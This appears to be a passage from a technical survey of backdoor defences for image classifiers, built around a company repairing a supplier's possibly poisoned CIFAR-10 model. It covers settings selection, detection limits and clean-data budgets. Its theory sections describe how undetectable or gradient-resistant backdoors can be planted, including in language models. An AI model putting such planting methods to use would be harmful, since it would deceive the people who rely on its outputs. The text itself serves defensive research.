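*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* uses the same proportions as the running example, a 10% poisoning rate and a 5% clean set, to compare four learning rates, which control the size of each fine-tuning step. A rate of 0.001 gave the best clean accuracy but failed against strong attacks such as Blended. The paper justifies its default of 0.01 by the low average ASR. A company that chose the rate by clean accuracy alone would pick 0.001, and its model could still contain the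 backdoor.

The pruning threshold of ANP is a better-documented case. ANP deletes every neuron whose score falls below the threshold, so a higher threshold removes more of the network. When Min and colleagues compared ANP with Feature Shift Tuning in 2023, they considered thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported results with a low ASR and good accuracy. This favoured ANP, a competitor to their own method, but no real defender could have chosen the threshold this way.

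To choose a threshold, the BackdoorBench code tries a range of values, discards those that change clean accuracy by a tenth or more of its original value, and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on the test images.

Xu and colleagues measured how much ANP benefits from using the ASR to choose its threshold. They reanalysed saved runs with a rule that ignores the ASR and takes the highest threshold within the same accuracy limit. ANP's average accuracy loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points on clean twins of BadNets models, and from 1.78 to 6.79 points on clean twins of WaNet models. On the BadNets twins, ANP's loss was less than half of I-BAU's under the original rule but larger than I-BAU's under the new one.

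The two rules selected the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on poisoned models, but in only 35 of 110 on clean twins. A clean twin has no backdoor to remove, so its ASR differs between thresholds mostly because of noise. The rule that uses the ASR therefore often selects a threshold that deletes very little, whereas a real defender can't use the ASR to decide when to stop pruning.

With either rule, ANP brought the ASR to 5% or less in all 11 BadNets runs and in 6 of 8 Blended runs. The hidden knowledge therefore made ANP look less harmful to clean models, but no better at removing backdoors. Choosing the learning rate without the ASR, however, could leave the backdoor in place.

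### Choosing settings with clean data only

The simplest rule is to use each defence's published default settings without tuning them. Abad and colleagues did this in their experiments because most papers give no clear strategy for choosing settings in an unfamiliar situation. They acknowledge that this approach probably understates what some defences can do.

A default can also fail to transfer. Wu and Wang use a threshold of 0.2 for ANP and report that values from 0.2 to 0.5 worked on four types of network. Min and colleagues searched a range that barely overlaps with this one, although both groups used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. The right threshold may therefore depend on details of the implementation, so the company should take the default and the code from the same source.

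Another rule is to clean as strongly as clean accuracy allows. Fine-pruning does this by deleting the least active neurons until accuracy on clean validation images drops noticeably. Liu and colleagues observed that pruning in this order first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, and then those that only triggered inputs activate. If the backdoor uses separate neurons in this way, pruning removes them before accuracy drops noticeably. An attacker who anticipates the defence can design a backdoor that still works when accuracy drops.

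*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) gives a similar procedure for models that process both images and text. The defender starts with a strong setting, measures performance on clean held-out data, and weakens the setting only if performance drops noticeably. Another setting, an angle, defaults to 50 degrees because the ASR stayed at 0% from 30 to 70 degrees. The researchers measured those ASRs in advance on known attacks, so any defender can use the default, though it is less reliable if the real attack differs from the ones they tested.

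The defender must decide how much accuracy loss to accept, which can determine whether the backdoor survives. When Xu and colleagues allowed ANP to lose only two points of accuracy in a separate set of experiments, it pruned too little, cleared the backdoor from just 3 of 14 models and left an average ASR of 51%. These experiments also used different code and a lower poisoning rate than those with the looser limit, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. In the running example, a limit of one tenth would let accuracy fall from 91.3% to about 82%, which many users would find unacceptable.

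A small validation set makes a tight limit on accuracy loss hard to enforce. An accuracy of 91% measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparing the models before and after the repair on the same images reduces the uncertainty, but a drop of one point could still be due to chance. If the repair also uses those images, the measured accuracy will be too high.

Wu and Wang suggest that the ASR can legitimately be used to tune the method on a known attack. They found that an ANP setting that worked well against BadNets also worked against Blended. The company could plant its own backdoor in a copy of the supplier's model and see which settings remove it. This works only if the planted backdoor is at least as hard to remove as the real one. A learning rate of 0.001, for instance, might remove a backdoor triggered by a simple patch but fail against Blended, so the company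 should plant several types of trigger at several poisoning rates.

### The defender in the running example

The company has the architecture and weights of the supplier's model and may change the weights. It has 2,500 correctly labelled images without triggers, of which it uses 2,000 for the repair and 500 for choosing settings and checking accuracy. It has one graphics card and can spend a day on the work. It does not have the supplier's training data, a clean twin or any other trusted model for the task.

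The company does not know whether the model has a backdoor, nor does it know the trigger, target class, poisoning rate or type of attack. The white square and the class "airplane" appear in the attacker's half of the threat model, but the company cannot use them. To choose settings, it can use published defaults, measure clean accuracy on the 500 images, or test on backdoors it plants in copies of the model. Before starting, it decides how much accuracy it can accept losing. Researchers testing a method under these assumptions may use the white square to measure the ASR, but only after fixing every setting.

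## Checking whether any defence can be guaranteed under those assumptions

A defence that passes tests against known attacks may still fail against a new one. A guarantee is a theorem that the defence works against every attacker with the stated powers. Such theorems exist, but each holds only for one type of attacker, one type of defender and one of four tasks.

Detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Reconstruction means finding the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. Removal means producing a model without the backdoor. Neutralising an input means flagging it or giving a safe answer for it, without changing the model.

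A defender who fails at one task can still succeed at another. For example, a company can delete its supplier's model and train its own, which removes every backdoor in the weights without detecting or reconstructing anything. The clean set in the running example is too small to train a new model, so we need to know how much a defender can guarantee while keeping what the supplier's model has learned.

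### Why detection needs an assumption about the data

A classifier learns any pattern in its training data that helps it predict the labels. Suppose some of the pictures in the class "airplane" come from an airline's archive that stamps a white square on every photo. A model trained on them may learn that a white square suggests an airplane. An attacker who stamped the same squares on the same pictures would produce an identical dataset, so no analysis of the data could tell the two cases apart, even with unlimited computing power.

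Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature without information about how the data should be structured. Defences that search training data for poisoned examples therefore depend on assumptions, which are often left implicit. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and derive a detection method from that assumption. The method loses its justification if some natural feature is stronger than the trigger.

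A clean set supplies part of the missing information. If the company's 250 airplane images contain no white squares, the company knows that a good classifier doesn't need white squares to recognise airplanes. But the model may also respond to genuine features that are too rare to appear among 2,500 images, such as an unusual type of aircraft. The company can't use the clean set to distinguish the model's response to such a feature from its response to a trigger.

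### Undetectable backdoors

Even a defender who knows what the data should look like may be unable to find a backdoor in a finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for an attacker who controls training. The attacker replaces the honest training algorithm with one that returns a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the classifier's answer by changing the input slightly.

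The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell whether a classifier came from the attacker's algorithm or the honest one. If $h$ is an honestly trained classifier, every efficient test $A$ must satisfy

$$\big|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\big| \leq n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter that the attacker can raise to make the backdoor harder to find. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$. A test with query access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while one with white-box access can also read every weight.

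The theorem for query access covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. A defender who reads the weights may notice the components added for the backdoor and be able to remove them. Without the key, however, even this defender cannot efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so detection and removal can be feasible when finding a trigger is not.

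For white-box access, the 2022 theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights. If the layer uses cosine functions (random Fourier features), the proof depends on certain lattice problems being hard, an assumption that post-quantum cryptography also relies on. If the layer uses ReLU functions, which are common in image networks, the proof depends on sparse PCA being hard, meaning that nobody can efficiently detect a faint, sparse pattern in random data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so giving the tester the training data does not help.

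The attacker activates these white-box backdoors by adding the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the cosine version, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial inputs stronger than the attacker's own.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) later extended white-box undetectability to more realistic networks, proving it for any training procedure that ends by obfuscating the network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is unintelligible. The proof assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation, under which nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs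 with the same behaviour. The backdoor is undetectable only if honest suppliers also obfuscate their models, so a buyer can avoid this attack by refusing obfuscated models.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* has the result closest to the running example. It covers pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and again assumes that sparse PCA is hard. The attacker edits the last, fully connected layers and adds random noise to hide the change. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 93.5% for a ResNet-18 and over 99% for two other networks. Across all datasets tested, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

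The theorem compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had similar noise added, because a pretrained model has no known distribution of clean weights to use as a reference. The theorem does not rule out a test that flags the noise itself. The paper does not count such a test as a sound detector because it would also reject harmless noisy models, but a cautious buyer might accept those false positives.

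In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a limit on how well any tester, even one with unlimited computing power, can distinguish backdoored models from honest ones. The result covers deep feedforward networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into $m$, with entries drawn from a normal distribution. The remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be integers within a bounded range. The total variation distance between the backdoored and honest models, which caps the advantage of any test, is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a layer that compresses 10,000 values into 100 gives a cap of 0.1.

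An attacker who knows this backdoor's secret vector can add it to an input, which changes the input a great deal but leaves the network's output almost the same. The backdoor does not send inputs to a target class. Models of this kind without the backdoor also contain such pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently without the secret. The theorem does not cover an ordinary image network that learns its first layer.

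### What the theorems say about further training

Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor, though it might remove one that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that any neural network can be converted into another that computes the same function but does not change at all under gradient descent, for any loss function and any number of steps. The converted network has one extra layer and is larger by only a constant factor.

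This happens because the new network contains three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote, so a small change to any single weight does not change the output. Gradient descent updates each weight according to how a small change to it affects the loss. Here that effect is zero for every weight, so every update is zero.

A defender would notice that fine-tuning had no effect, and could find the three copies by inspecting the network. The theorem also doesn't cover pruning or other methods that change many weights without following a gradient. It is mainly useful as a counterexample to any general claim that enough fine-tuning removes every backdoor.

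The 2022 paper leaves open whether the backdoors that are undetectable from the weights can also survive gradient descent. In the experiments in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate much more in some settings than in others.

### Neutralising single inputs

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor in a model may still be able to recognise an input that activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game with four steps:

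1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from an agreed class. Every function in the class answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and must say which. The defender can read the function and see its answers on further random inputs.

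A class is defendable with confidence $1 - \delta$ if some defence strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker. The trigger in this game is a single input chosen at random, and the attacker must be able to plant a backdoor there. If the attacker could choose the input, hiding the backdoor would be too easy.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best confidence depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it also determines how many examples a learner needs. The best confidence is

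$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. Defence therefore works when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

In the winning strategy, the defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the received function, learns a fresh function from them and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. A sample this small contains no altered inputs at least four times out of five. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the received function's answer. The condition limits $d$ because the learner needs a larger sample when $d$ is large, and a larger sample is more likely to include altered inputs.

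The proof sketch gives a failure probability of at most about $15d\varepsilon$. For a class with $d = 100$ and a backdoor that alters one input in 100,000, this bound is 1.5%. If $d$ is ten million, the backdoor can alter at most one input in ten billion for the bound to stay at 1.5%.

This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for every class that is efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can quickly find a nearly correct function from random labelled examples. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, at least if programs can consult a shared random function. Defending can also be faster than learning for small decision trees. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because a branch that very few inputs reach must be deep.

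If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits can do noticeably better than guessing. This rules out a guarantee that relies only on the network's size. It does not show that backdoors in ordinarily trained networks are this hard to catch, because the proof uses a deliberately obfuscated function.

The positive results do not apply to the company's white square. In the game, the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, but the company's ordinary images never contain the square. The attacker designed the trigger, which the game's rules do not allow.

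Another approach limits how far the trigger can change an input. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues analyses smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's outputs. Two inputs closer together than a chosen distance $\sigma$ then receive nearly the same output, even if an attacker built the model. The theorem covers numerical outputs within a fixed range, and smoothing preserves accuracy only if the true answers vary smoothly. A larger $\sigma$ blocks larger triggers but reduces accuracy more. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a trigger that exceeds it, and a square that turns dark pixels white may well do so.

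### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how a defender can remove even an undetectable backdoor. They use a comparison they credit to Or Zamir: washing one's hands removes germs without finding them first, and does no harm if there are none.

The approach builds on an old idea in computer science. Suppose a program adds and subtracts single digits modulo 10 but is wrong on some inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random digit, say 4, and uses the program to compute 7 + 4 and 5 − 4. Both answers are 1, and adding them gives the correct result, 2. The user repeats this with other random digits and takes the most common answer. The method works without locating the program's errors, as long as they are rare enough among the random inputs it uses.

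Removing a backdoor this way requires defining success without referring to the backdoor. In the 2024 definition, the defender specifies a distribution of clean models that does not depend on the received model. A repair is secure if its output follows almost exactly that distribution whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, so the attacker's choice has almost no influence on the result.

The strongest theorem covers functions on strings of $n$ binary values, with all strings equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of parity patterns, each recording whether a certain group of values contains an odd number of ones. A function is "Fourier-heavy" if every pattern it uses has a substantial weight. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the values.

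If the true labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function and the received model is accurate, every pattern that matters must also have a noticeable weight in the model, because an attacker cannot hide one without making the model inaccurate. The defender queries the model to find these patterns, then estimates their weights afresh from clean examples, so only the list of patterns comes from the attacker's model. For some of these functions, the repair is more efficient than learning from scratch.

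A version that needs fewer resources neutralises one input at a time when the true labels are close to a linear function. The defender queries the model at two random points on a line through the input, extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the correct output for the input, and takes the median of several such estimates. This needs no clean examples, but it magnifies the model's errors. To get within $\delta$ of the right answer on an input of $n$ numbers, the basic method needs a model that is almost always accurate to within $\delta/20n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the model's errors would almost always have to be about 61,000 times smaller than $\delta$. Goldwasser and colleagues also treat polynomial functions, for which the method magnifies errors even more.

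These methods query the model at random points across the whole input range, whereas smoothing queries it near the suspicious input. According to the 2024 paper, an attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the model's outputs everywhere near it, so averaging those outputs preserves the error. This is consistent with the earlier smoothing theorem, which limits how much a small change can move the output but does not guarantee that the output is correct at a point the attacker chose.

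The guarantee needs two conditions. The received model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of clean examples, and the true labels must follow one of the simple patterns above. Security depends only on the second condition. That condition concerns the task, which the attacker does not control, so security holds however the attacker builds the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no secure repair of this kind can work for every data distribution.

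This reverses the roles in the game of Christiano and colleagues, where the attacker chooses the distribution and the input is drawn at random. The 2024 version suits the company better, because the company's attacker chooses which images to submit. The obstacle is the assumption about the labels, since none of these theorems covers the relation between pixels and labels such as "cat" or "truck". Pixels in photographs are also far from uniformly random.

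### Reconstructing the trigger rule

The attackers in the undetectability theorems control training or edit weights. An attacker who can only poison labels is weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that others can learn any trigger rule this attacker installs.

The proof is short. Let $V(x)$ equal 1 if an input $x$ is triggered and 0 otherwise. The attacker has a sample $S$ of $m$ inputs labelled according to $V$ and runs a training procedure on it. Nothing else in the training depends on $V$. Let $B(M, x)$ equal 1 if model $M$ shows the backdoor behaviour on $x$. Now define

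$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\, x)$$

Computing $h_S(x)$ means training the model on $S$ and checking whether its backdoor fires on $x$. If the attack works, the backdoor fires on nearly all triggered inputs and on few others. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the share of triggered inputs it misses and $\varepsilon_0$ the share of ordinary inputs on which it fires by mistake. Then

$$\Pr[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] \leq \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

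The attacker's training procedure is therefore a way to learn $V$ from $m$ labelled examples. A defender with $m$ such examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and obtain an equally accurate rule. For the same reason, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient attacker can install it through labels. Keeping part of the rule secret does not help the attacker, because the secret can affect the weights only through those labels.

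The theorem covers dirty-label attacks such as BadNets. It doesn't directly cover clean-label attacks, because it requires the triggered inputs used in training and in the attack to come from the same distribution. A clean-label attacker might, for example, add triggered airplanes to the training data but later submit triggered cats.

Kaneko tested the result on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list counted as triggered if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggered lists, the attackers' models separated new triggered lists from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy. The defenders trained on the same number of labelled lists and reached 85% to 93%.

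The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Both sides scored within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The attackers' models scored 82% to 87% on their own training lists, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. At this size the rule is hard for gradient-based training, though not necessarily for every algorithm.

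Three published attacks on language models gave similar results. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the attackers' accuracy was 86% and the defenders' was 84%. The figures were 79% and 80% for a writing style, and 90% and 88% for a statistical pattern of words.

### What this gives a defender with only clean examples

The company does not have the observations the theorem requires. None of its 2,500 images contains a trigger, so every label $V(x)$ is 0. The rule "no image is triggered" fits this sample perfectly but misses every white square. More clean images would not help, because they would fit that rule too.

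Even with the poisoned model, the company lacks an image with the trigger on it. In one sense it already has the trigger rule, since it can run the model on any image and see whether the answer is "airplane". Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access does not by itself yield representative trigger examples, and suggests collecting them from deliberate attack tests or after an incident.

One experiment shows how far a search for triggers can replace such observations. A text counted as triggered if it contained all of $k$ secret strings. The defender used Piccolo, which searches a model for likely triggers, to propose texts, then labelled them by checking whether the backdoored model gave the attacker's response. For $k$ up to 2, this worked as well as having the true labels. For $k$ from 3 to 8, it needed roughly three times as many examples. At $k = 10$, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy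 with 10,000 examples.

This defender started without any triggered texts but knew the exact response the attacker wanted and used it to guide the search. The company could imitate this by trying each of its 10 classes as the target. However, the experiment tested only one family of text triggers, and there is no proof that the search will succeed on a new one.

A reconstructed rule lets the defender block triggered inputs but, as Kaneko notes, does not remove the backdoor from the model. The triggered observations themselves are more useful for that, because with their true labels they allow nearly exact purification.

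### Which combinations allow a guarantee

The table assumes that the defender wants to keep the model's accuracy and cannot train a replacement.

| Attacker | Defender | Task | What theory offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| poisons labels only | has as many labelled trigger observations as the attacker used, and knows the training procedure | reconstruction | a guarantee |
| poisons training data | has the weights and clean examples only | removal | no guarantee, only experiments |
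| supplies any accurate model | has query access and clean examples, and knows that the true labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function | removal | a guarantee |
| supplies any accurate model | has query access, and knows that the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function | neutralising single inputs | a guarantee, with magnified errors |
| plants a rare change at a random input, within an efficiently learnable class | can read the function and draw random inputs | flagging single inputs | a guarantee |
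| changes inputs by less than a known distance | has query access and can average outputs | neutralising single inputs | the output cannot move much |
| controls training or edits weights | has the weights | detection | a proof of impossibility for some networks |
| controls training or edits weights of an ordinary image network | has the weights and clean examples | removal | no guarantee, only experiments |

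A buyer can sometimes obtain a guarantee by changing the arrangement with the supplier. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues discussed having the supplier prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed training algorithm. The buyer would also have to provide the random numbers or verify how the supplier generated them, because tampering with them is enough to plant a backdoor. Producing such a proof takes the supplier considerably more work than the training itself, and the approach does not suit a buyer who also relies on the supplier's expertise. It would not protect against poisoned data either, since running the agreed algorithm on poisoned data still produces a backdoor.

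The company's threat model excludes the attackers in the undetectability theorems, so its task has not been proved impossible. But the company has no triggered images, and nobody has shown that photographs meet the conditions for removing a backdoor without detecting it. The company can also only approximate the bound that Wei and colleagues minimise. It therefore has to choose a purification method based on results from experiments that match its assumptions.

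## Setting the fine-tuning budget: how much clean data, and from where

Most purification methods train the poisoned model further on the clean set, so their results depend on how many clean images the defender has, where the images came from, and how much the defender trains on them.

### Examples and training

The amount of training depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and which layers the defender updates. With a fixed number of passes through the clean set, a larger set also means more steps. Ten passes in batches of 128 images take about 40 steps with 500 images, 200 with 2,500 and 3,900 with 50,000.

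In plain gradient descent, step $t$ moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta_t$ times the gradient $g_t$. After $T$ steps, the weights can have moved from their starting point $\theta_0$ by at most

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \leq \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, \|g_t\|$$

If the fine-tuning updates are small in total, the fine-tuned model stays close to the poisoned one and probably keeps its backdoor. The total can be small because there were few steps, the learning rate was low, or the model already classified the clean images well and its gradients were therefore close to zero. Large updates may also fail, since they can move the weights in a direction that doesn't remove the backdoor.

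Too much training on too few images causes overfitting. A network with millions of weights can fit 500 images perfectly by relying on their accidental details, and then do worse on new ones. Overfitting may also leave the backdoor in place, because the gradients shrink and the weights stop changing once the network fits the images.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of the learning rate on eight CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor, using 5% clean data and ten passes. They counted a backdoor as cleared if the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5% or less. A learning rate of 0.02 cleared the backdoor from two models and lowered accuracy by 1.17 points. A rate of 0.05 cleared it from all eight but lowered accuracy by 4.28 points.

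The amount of fine-tuning that cleans one model may be too little for another. BackdoorBench's fine-tuning settings removed the backdoor from all 11 BadNets models that Xu and colleagues built with the benchmark's code, but from only one of the eight they built with their own code. Those eight used a slightly different network and a poisoning rate of 5% instead of 10%.

Updating fewer layers reduces the risk of overfitting but limits what fine-tuning can change. Min and colleagues fine-tuned various combinations of the feature layers and the last layer, but none removed backdoors reliably. A defender can also update part of every layer. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) break each weight matrix into components and adjust only the components' strengths, which makes their method almost five times faster.

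### The 5% convention

Many papers give the defender clean data equal to 5% of the training set. *Neural Attention Distillation* did so in 2021, and *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (Yue, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gives 5% as an example of what a defender might have. Xu and colleagues call it the standard budget. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei and colleagues justify the figure by citing earlier studies and noting that most methods work with that much data. The figure is therefore a convention that makes papers comparable rather than a calculation of how much data removal requires. Karim and colleagues put the usual range at 0.1% to 10%, depending on the dataset.

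Simple methods can fail even with 5% clean data. Amula and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models with about 5% clean data after an attacker had poisoned 1% of the training set. The attack success rate fell from 89% to 8% for BadNets, but only from 92.9% to 92.4% for Blended and from 89% to 84% for SIG.

A percentage also doesn't show how many images there are or how much work it takes to check them. The hours below are based on one person spending five seconds on each image.

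| Clean set | Images | Images per class | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 250 | 3.5 |
| 1% of ImageNet-1K | 12,800 | 13 | 18 |
| 5% of ImageNet-1K | 64,000 | 64 | 89 |
| 1% of ImageNet-6K | 78,000 | 13 | 108 |
| 40% of ImageNet-1K | 512,466 | 512 | 712 |

Schneider and colleagues tested universal backdoors on ImageNet-6K, a set of 7.8 million images in 6,000 classes. They point out that checking 1% of it takes more work than checking all of CIFAR-100. If the clean set is a fixed percentage of the training data, checking it can take an afternoon for CIFAR-10 but more than two working weeks for ImageNet-1K, which still gets only a quarter as many clean images per class.

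### What happens as the clean set shrinks

In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 purification methods with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. They used eight attacks, three datasets, four network architectures and three poisoning rates, and repeated each test with ten random draws of clean images, for a total of 122,236 experiments.

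All three sizes are below the conventional 5% on CIFAR-10, where 100 images per class is 2% of the training set. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 500 training images per class, 100 images is 20%. The comparison therefore shows how methods respond to fewer images per class, but it doesn't test the 5% figure directly.

Having fewer images hurt fine-tuning methods most. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that looks for weights that stay accurate when changed slightly, both lost much more clean accuracy and classified fewer triggered images correctly. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) showed the same trend, but less strongly. Dunnett and colleagues attribute these losses to overfitting, because the methods do little to limit how far the weights can move to fit a handful of images.

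Most pruning methods changed less. ANP's clean accuracy held steady, though its median ASR rose as the number of images fell. Pruning can only weaken or remove what the network already contains, which probably gives the network fewer ways to memorise the clean images. But across all settings, no newer pruning method had better median results than fine-pruning, which dates from 2018. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU removed backdoors better than plain fine-tuning, and both reduced accuracy more.

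Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of clean-set sizes on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 models, each consisting of a model with a BadNets backdoor and its clean twin. Their version of fine-pruning deleted 30% of the channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) in most layers, then trained for ten passes. Plain fine-tuning also ran for ten passes, at a learning rate of 0.02.

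| Clean data | Images | Fine-pruning: points lost by clean twin | Fine-pruning: backdoors cleared | Fine-tuning: points lost by clean twin | Fine-tuning: backdoors cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 3.19 | 10 of 10 | 0.57 | 1 of 10 |
| 2.5% | 1,250 | 2.88 | 10 of 10 | 0.67 | 1 of 10 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
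| 20% | 10,000 | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning removed nearly every backdoor even with 500 images. Extra images mainly helped the network recover the accuracy it lost when channels were pruned. Whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the size of the clean set. The 1% result had the highest clean accuracy even though every backdoor survived, so a defender who checked only clean accuracy would have preferred it.

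In the fine-tuning columns, going from 1% to 100% of the data also multiplies the number of training steps by 100, so the table can't show whether fine-tuning needed more images or just more training. The higher learning rate cleared all eight models with 5% clean data, which suggests that stronger training can replace some of the missing images if the defender accepts a larger loss of accuracy. Xu and colleagues make the same point about the accuracy lost to fine-tuning, which rises until the clean set reaches 10% and then falls. At first, adding images adds steps that disturb the model, but a larger clean set resembles the full training data closely enough to preserve what the model learned.

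A drop in accuracy after a defence is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the clean set. Five defence papers that Xu and colleagues audited report drops of between 0.2 and 3.6 points, excluding cases where accuracy rose. On models without a backdoor, the drop from fine-pruning varies across almost this whole range when only the amount of clean data changes.

### When 5% is far too little

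Schneider and colleagues planted a universal backdoor with 1,000 targets in an ImageNet-1K model. Fine-tuning on clean data equal to 1% of the training set only slightly weakened it. The fine-tuning ran for 5,000 steps in batches of 128, or about 50 passes through the clean images, which is plenty. But the learning rate was low, and the researchers stopped any defence that reduced clean accuracy by more than 2%.

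Removing the backdoor completely within the same accuracy limit took about 40% of the training set. The researchers also doubled the learning rate for this experiment, which they considered suitable for the larger clean set. A defender willing to lose more accuracy could have weakened the backdoor further with fewer images. But a victim who can check half a million images could almost train a new model instead.

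The 40% figure comes from one network and one attack. It shouldn't be applied to a single-target backdoor on CIFAR-10, where fine-pruning succeeded with 500 images. But it shows that a defender who wrongly assumes a single target can badly underestimate how much clean data they need.

### Methods for a few images, or none

Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) is a pruning method for very small clean sets. Its designers found that ANP stopped working on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 images, so they replaced ANP's search for harmful changes to the weights with a search for a single harmful change applied to every image. Dunnett and colleagues, however, found that ANP consistently did better than AWM in their experiments. They also note that the 100-image limit comes from one dataset and may not apply to others.

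Yue and colleagues reconstruct the trigger and then train the model to treat triggered and plain images alike. They report good results with 5% clean data. When Amula and colleagues varied the size of the clean set, Yue's method lost at least 20 points of accuracy, while Amula's barely changed. The size of that gap needs independent confirmation because Amula and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

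Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) uses no images. It calculates from the weights how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input, and removes channels that score far above their layer's average. Dunnett and colleagues found that its median accuracy loss was similar to that of fine-pruning, but its losses varied much more and were large on one architecture, EfficientNet. The defender also has to choose the cutoff for removing channels without clean images to check it.

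Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data (BCU) needs images but no labels. It replaces some of the network's weights with random values, then trains the network to reproduce its original outputs on ordinary images. Ideally, the network relearns the task but not the backdoor. The images can come from a different source than the training data. BCU would suit a company with many unlabelled images, but Dunnett and colleagues left it out of their tests because a fair trial would have required several extra datasets.

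### Where the images come from

Wei and colleagues kept the clean set at 5% and changed its source. They tested seven attacks, all with a poisoning rate of 10%, and seven defences. The clean images came from five main sources:

- **Seen images** are clean examples from the data that trained the poisoned model.
- **Reserved images** come from the same dataset, but the researchers kept them out of training.
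- **Brightness-shifted images** have lighting changes that the model did not encounter in training.
- **Synthetic images** come from generative models.
- **External images** come from another collection. For CIFAR-10, the researchers shrank pictures of the same classes from ImageNet.

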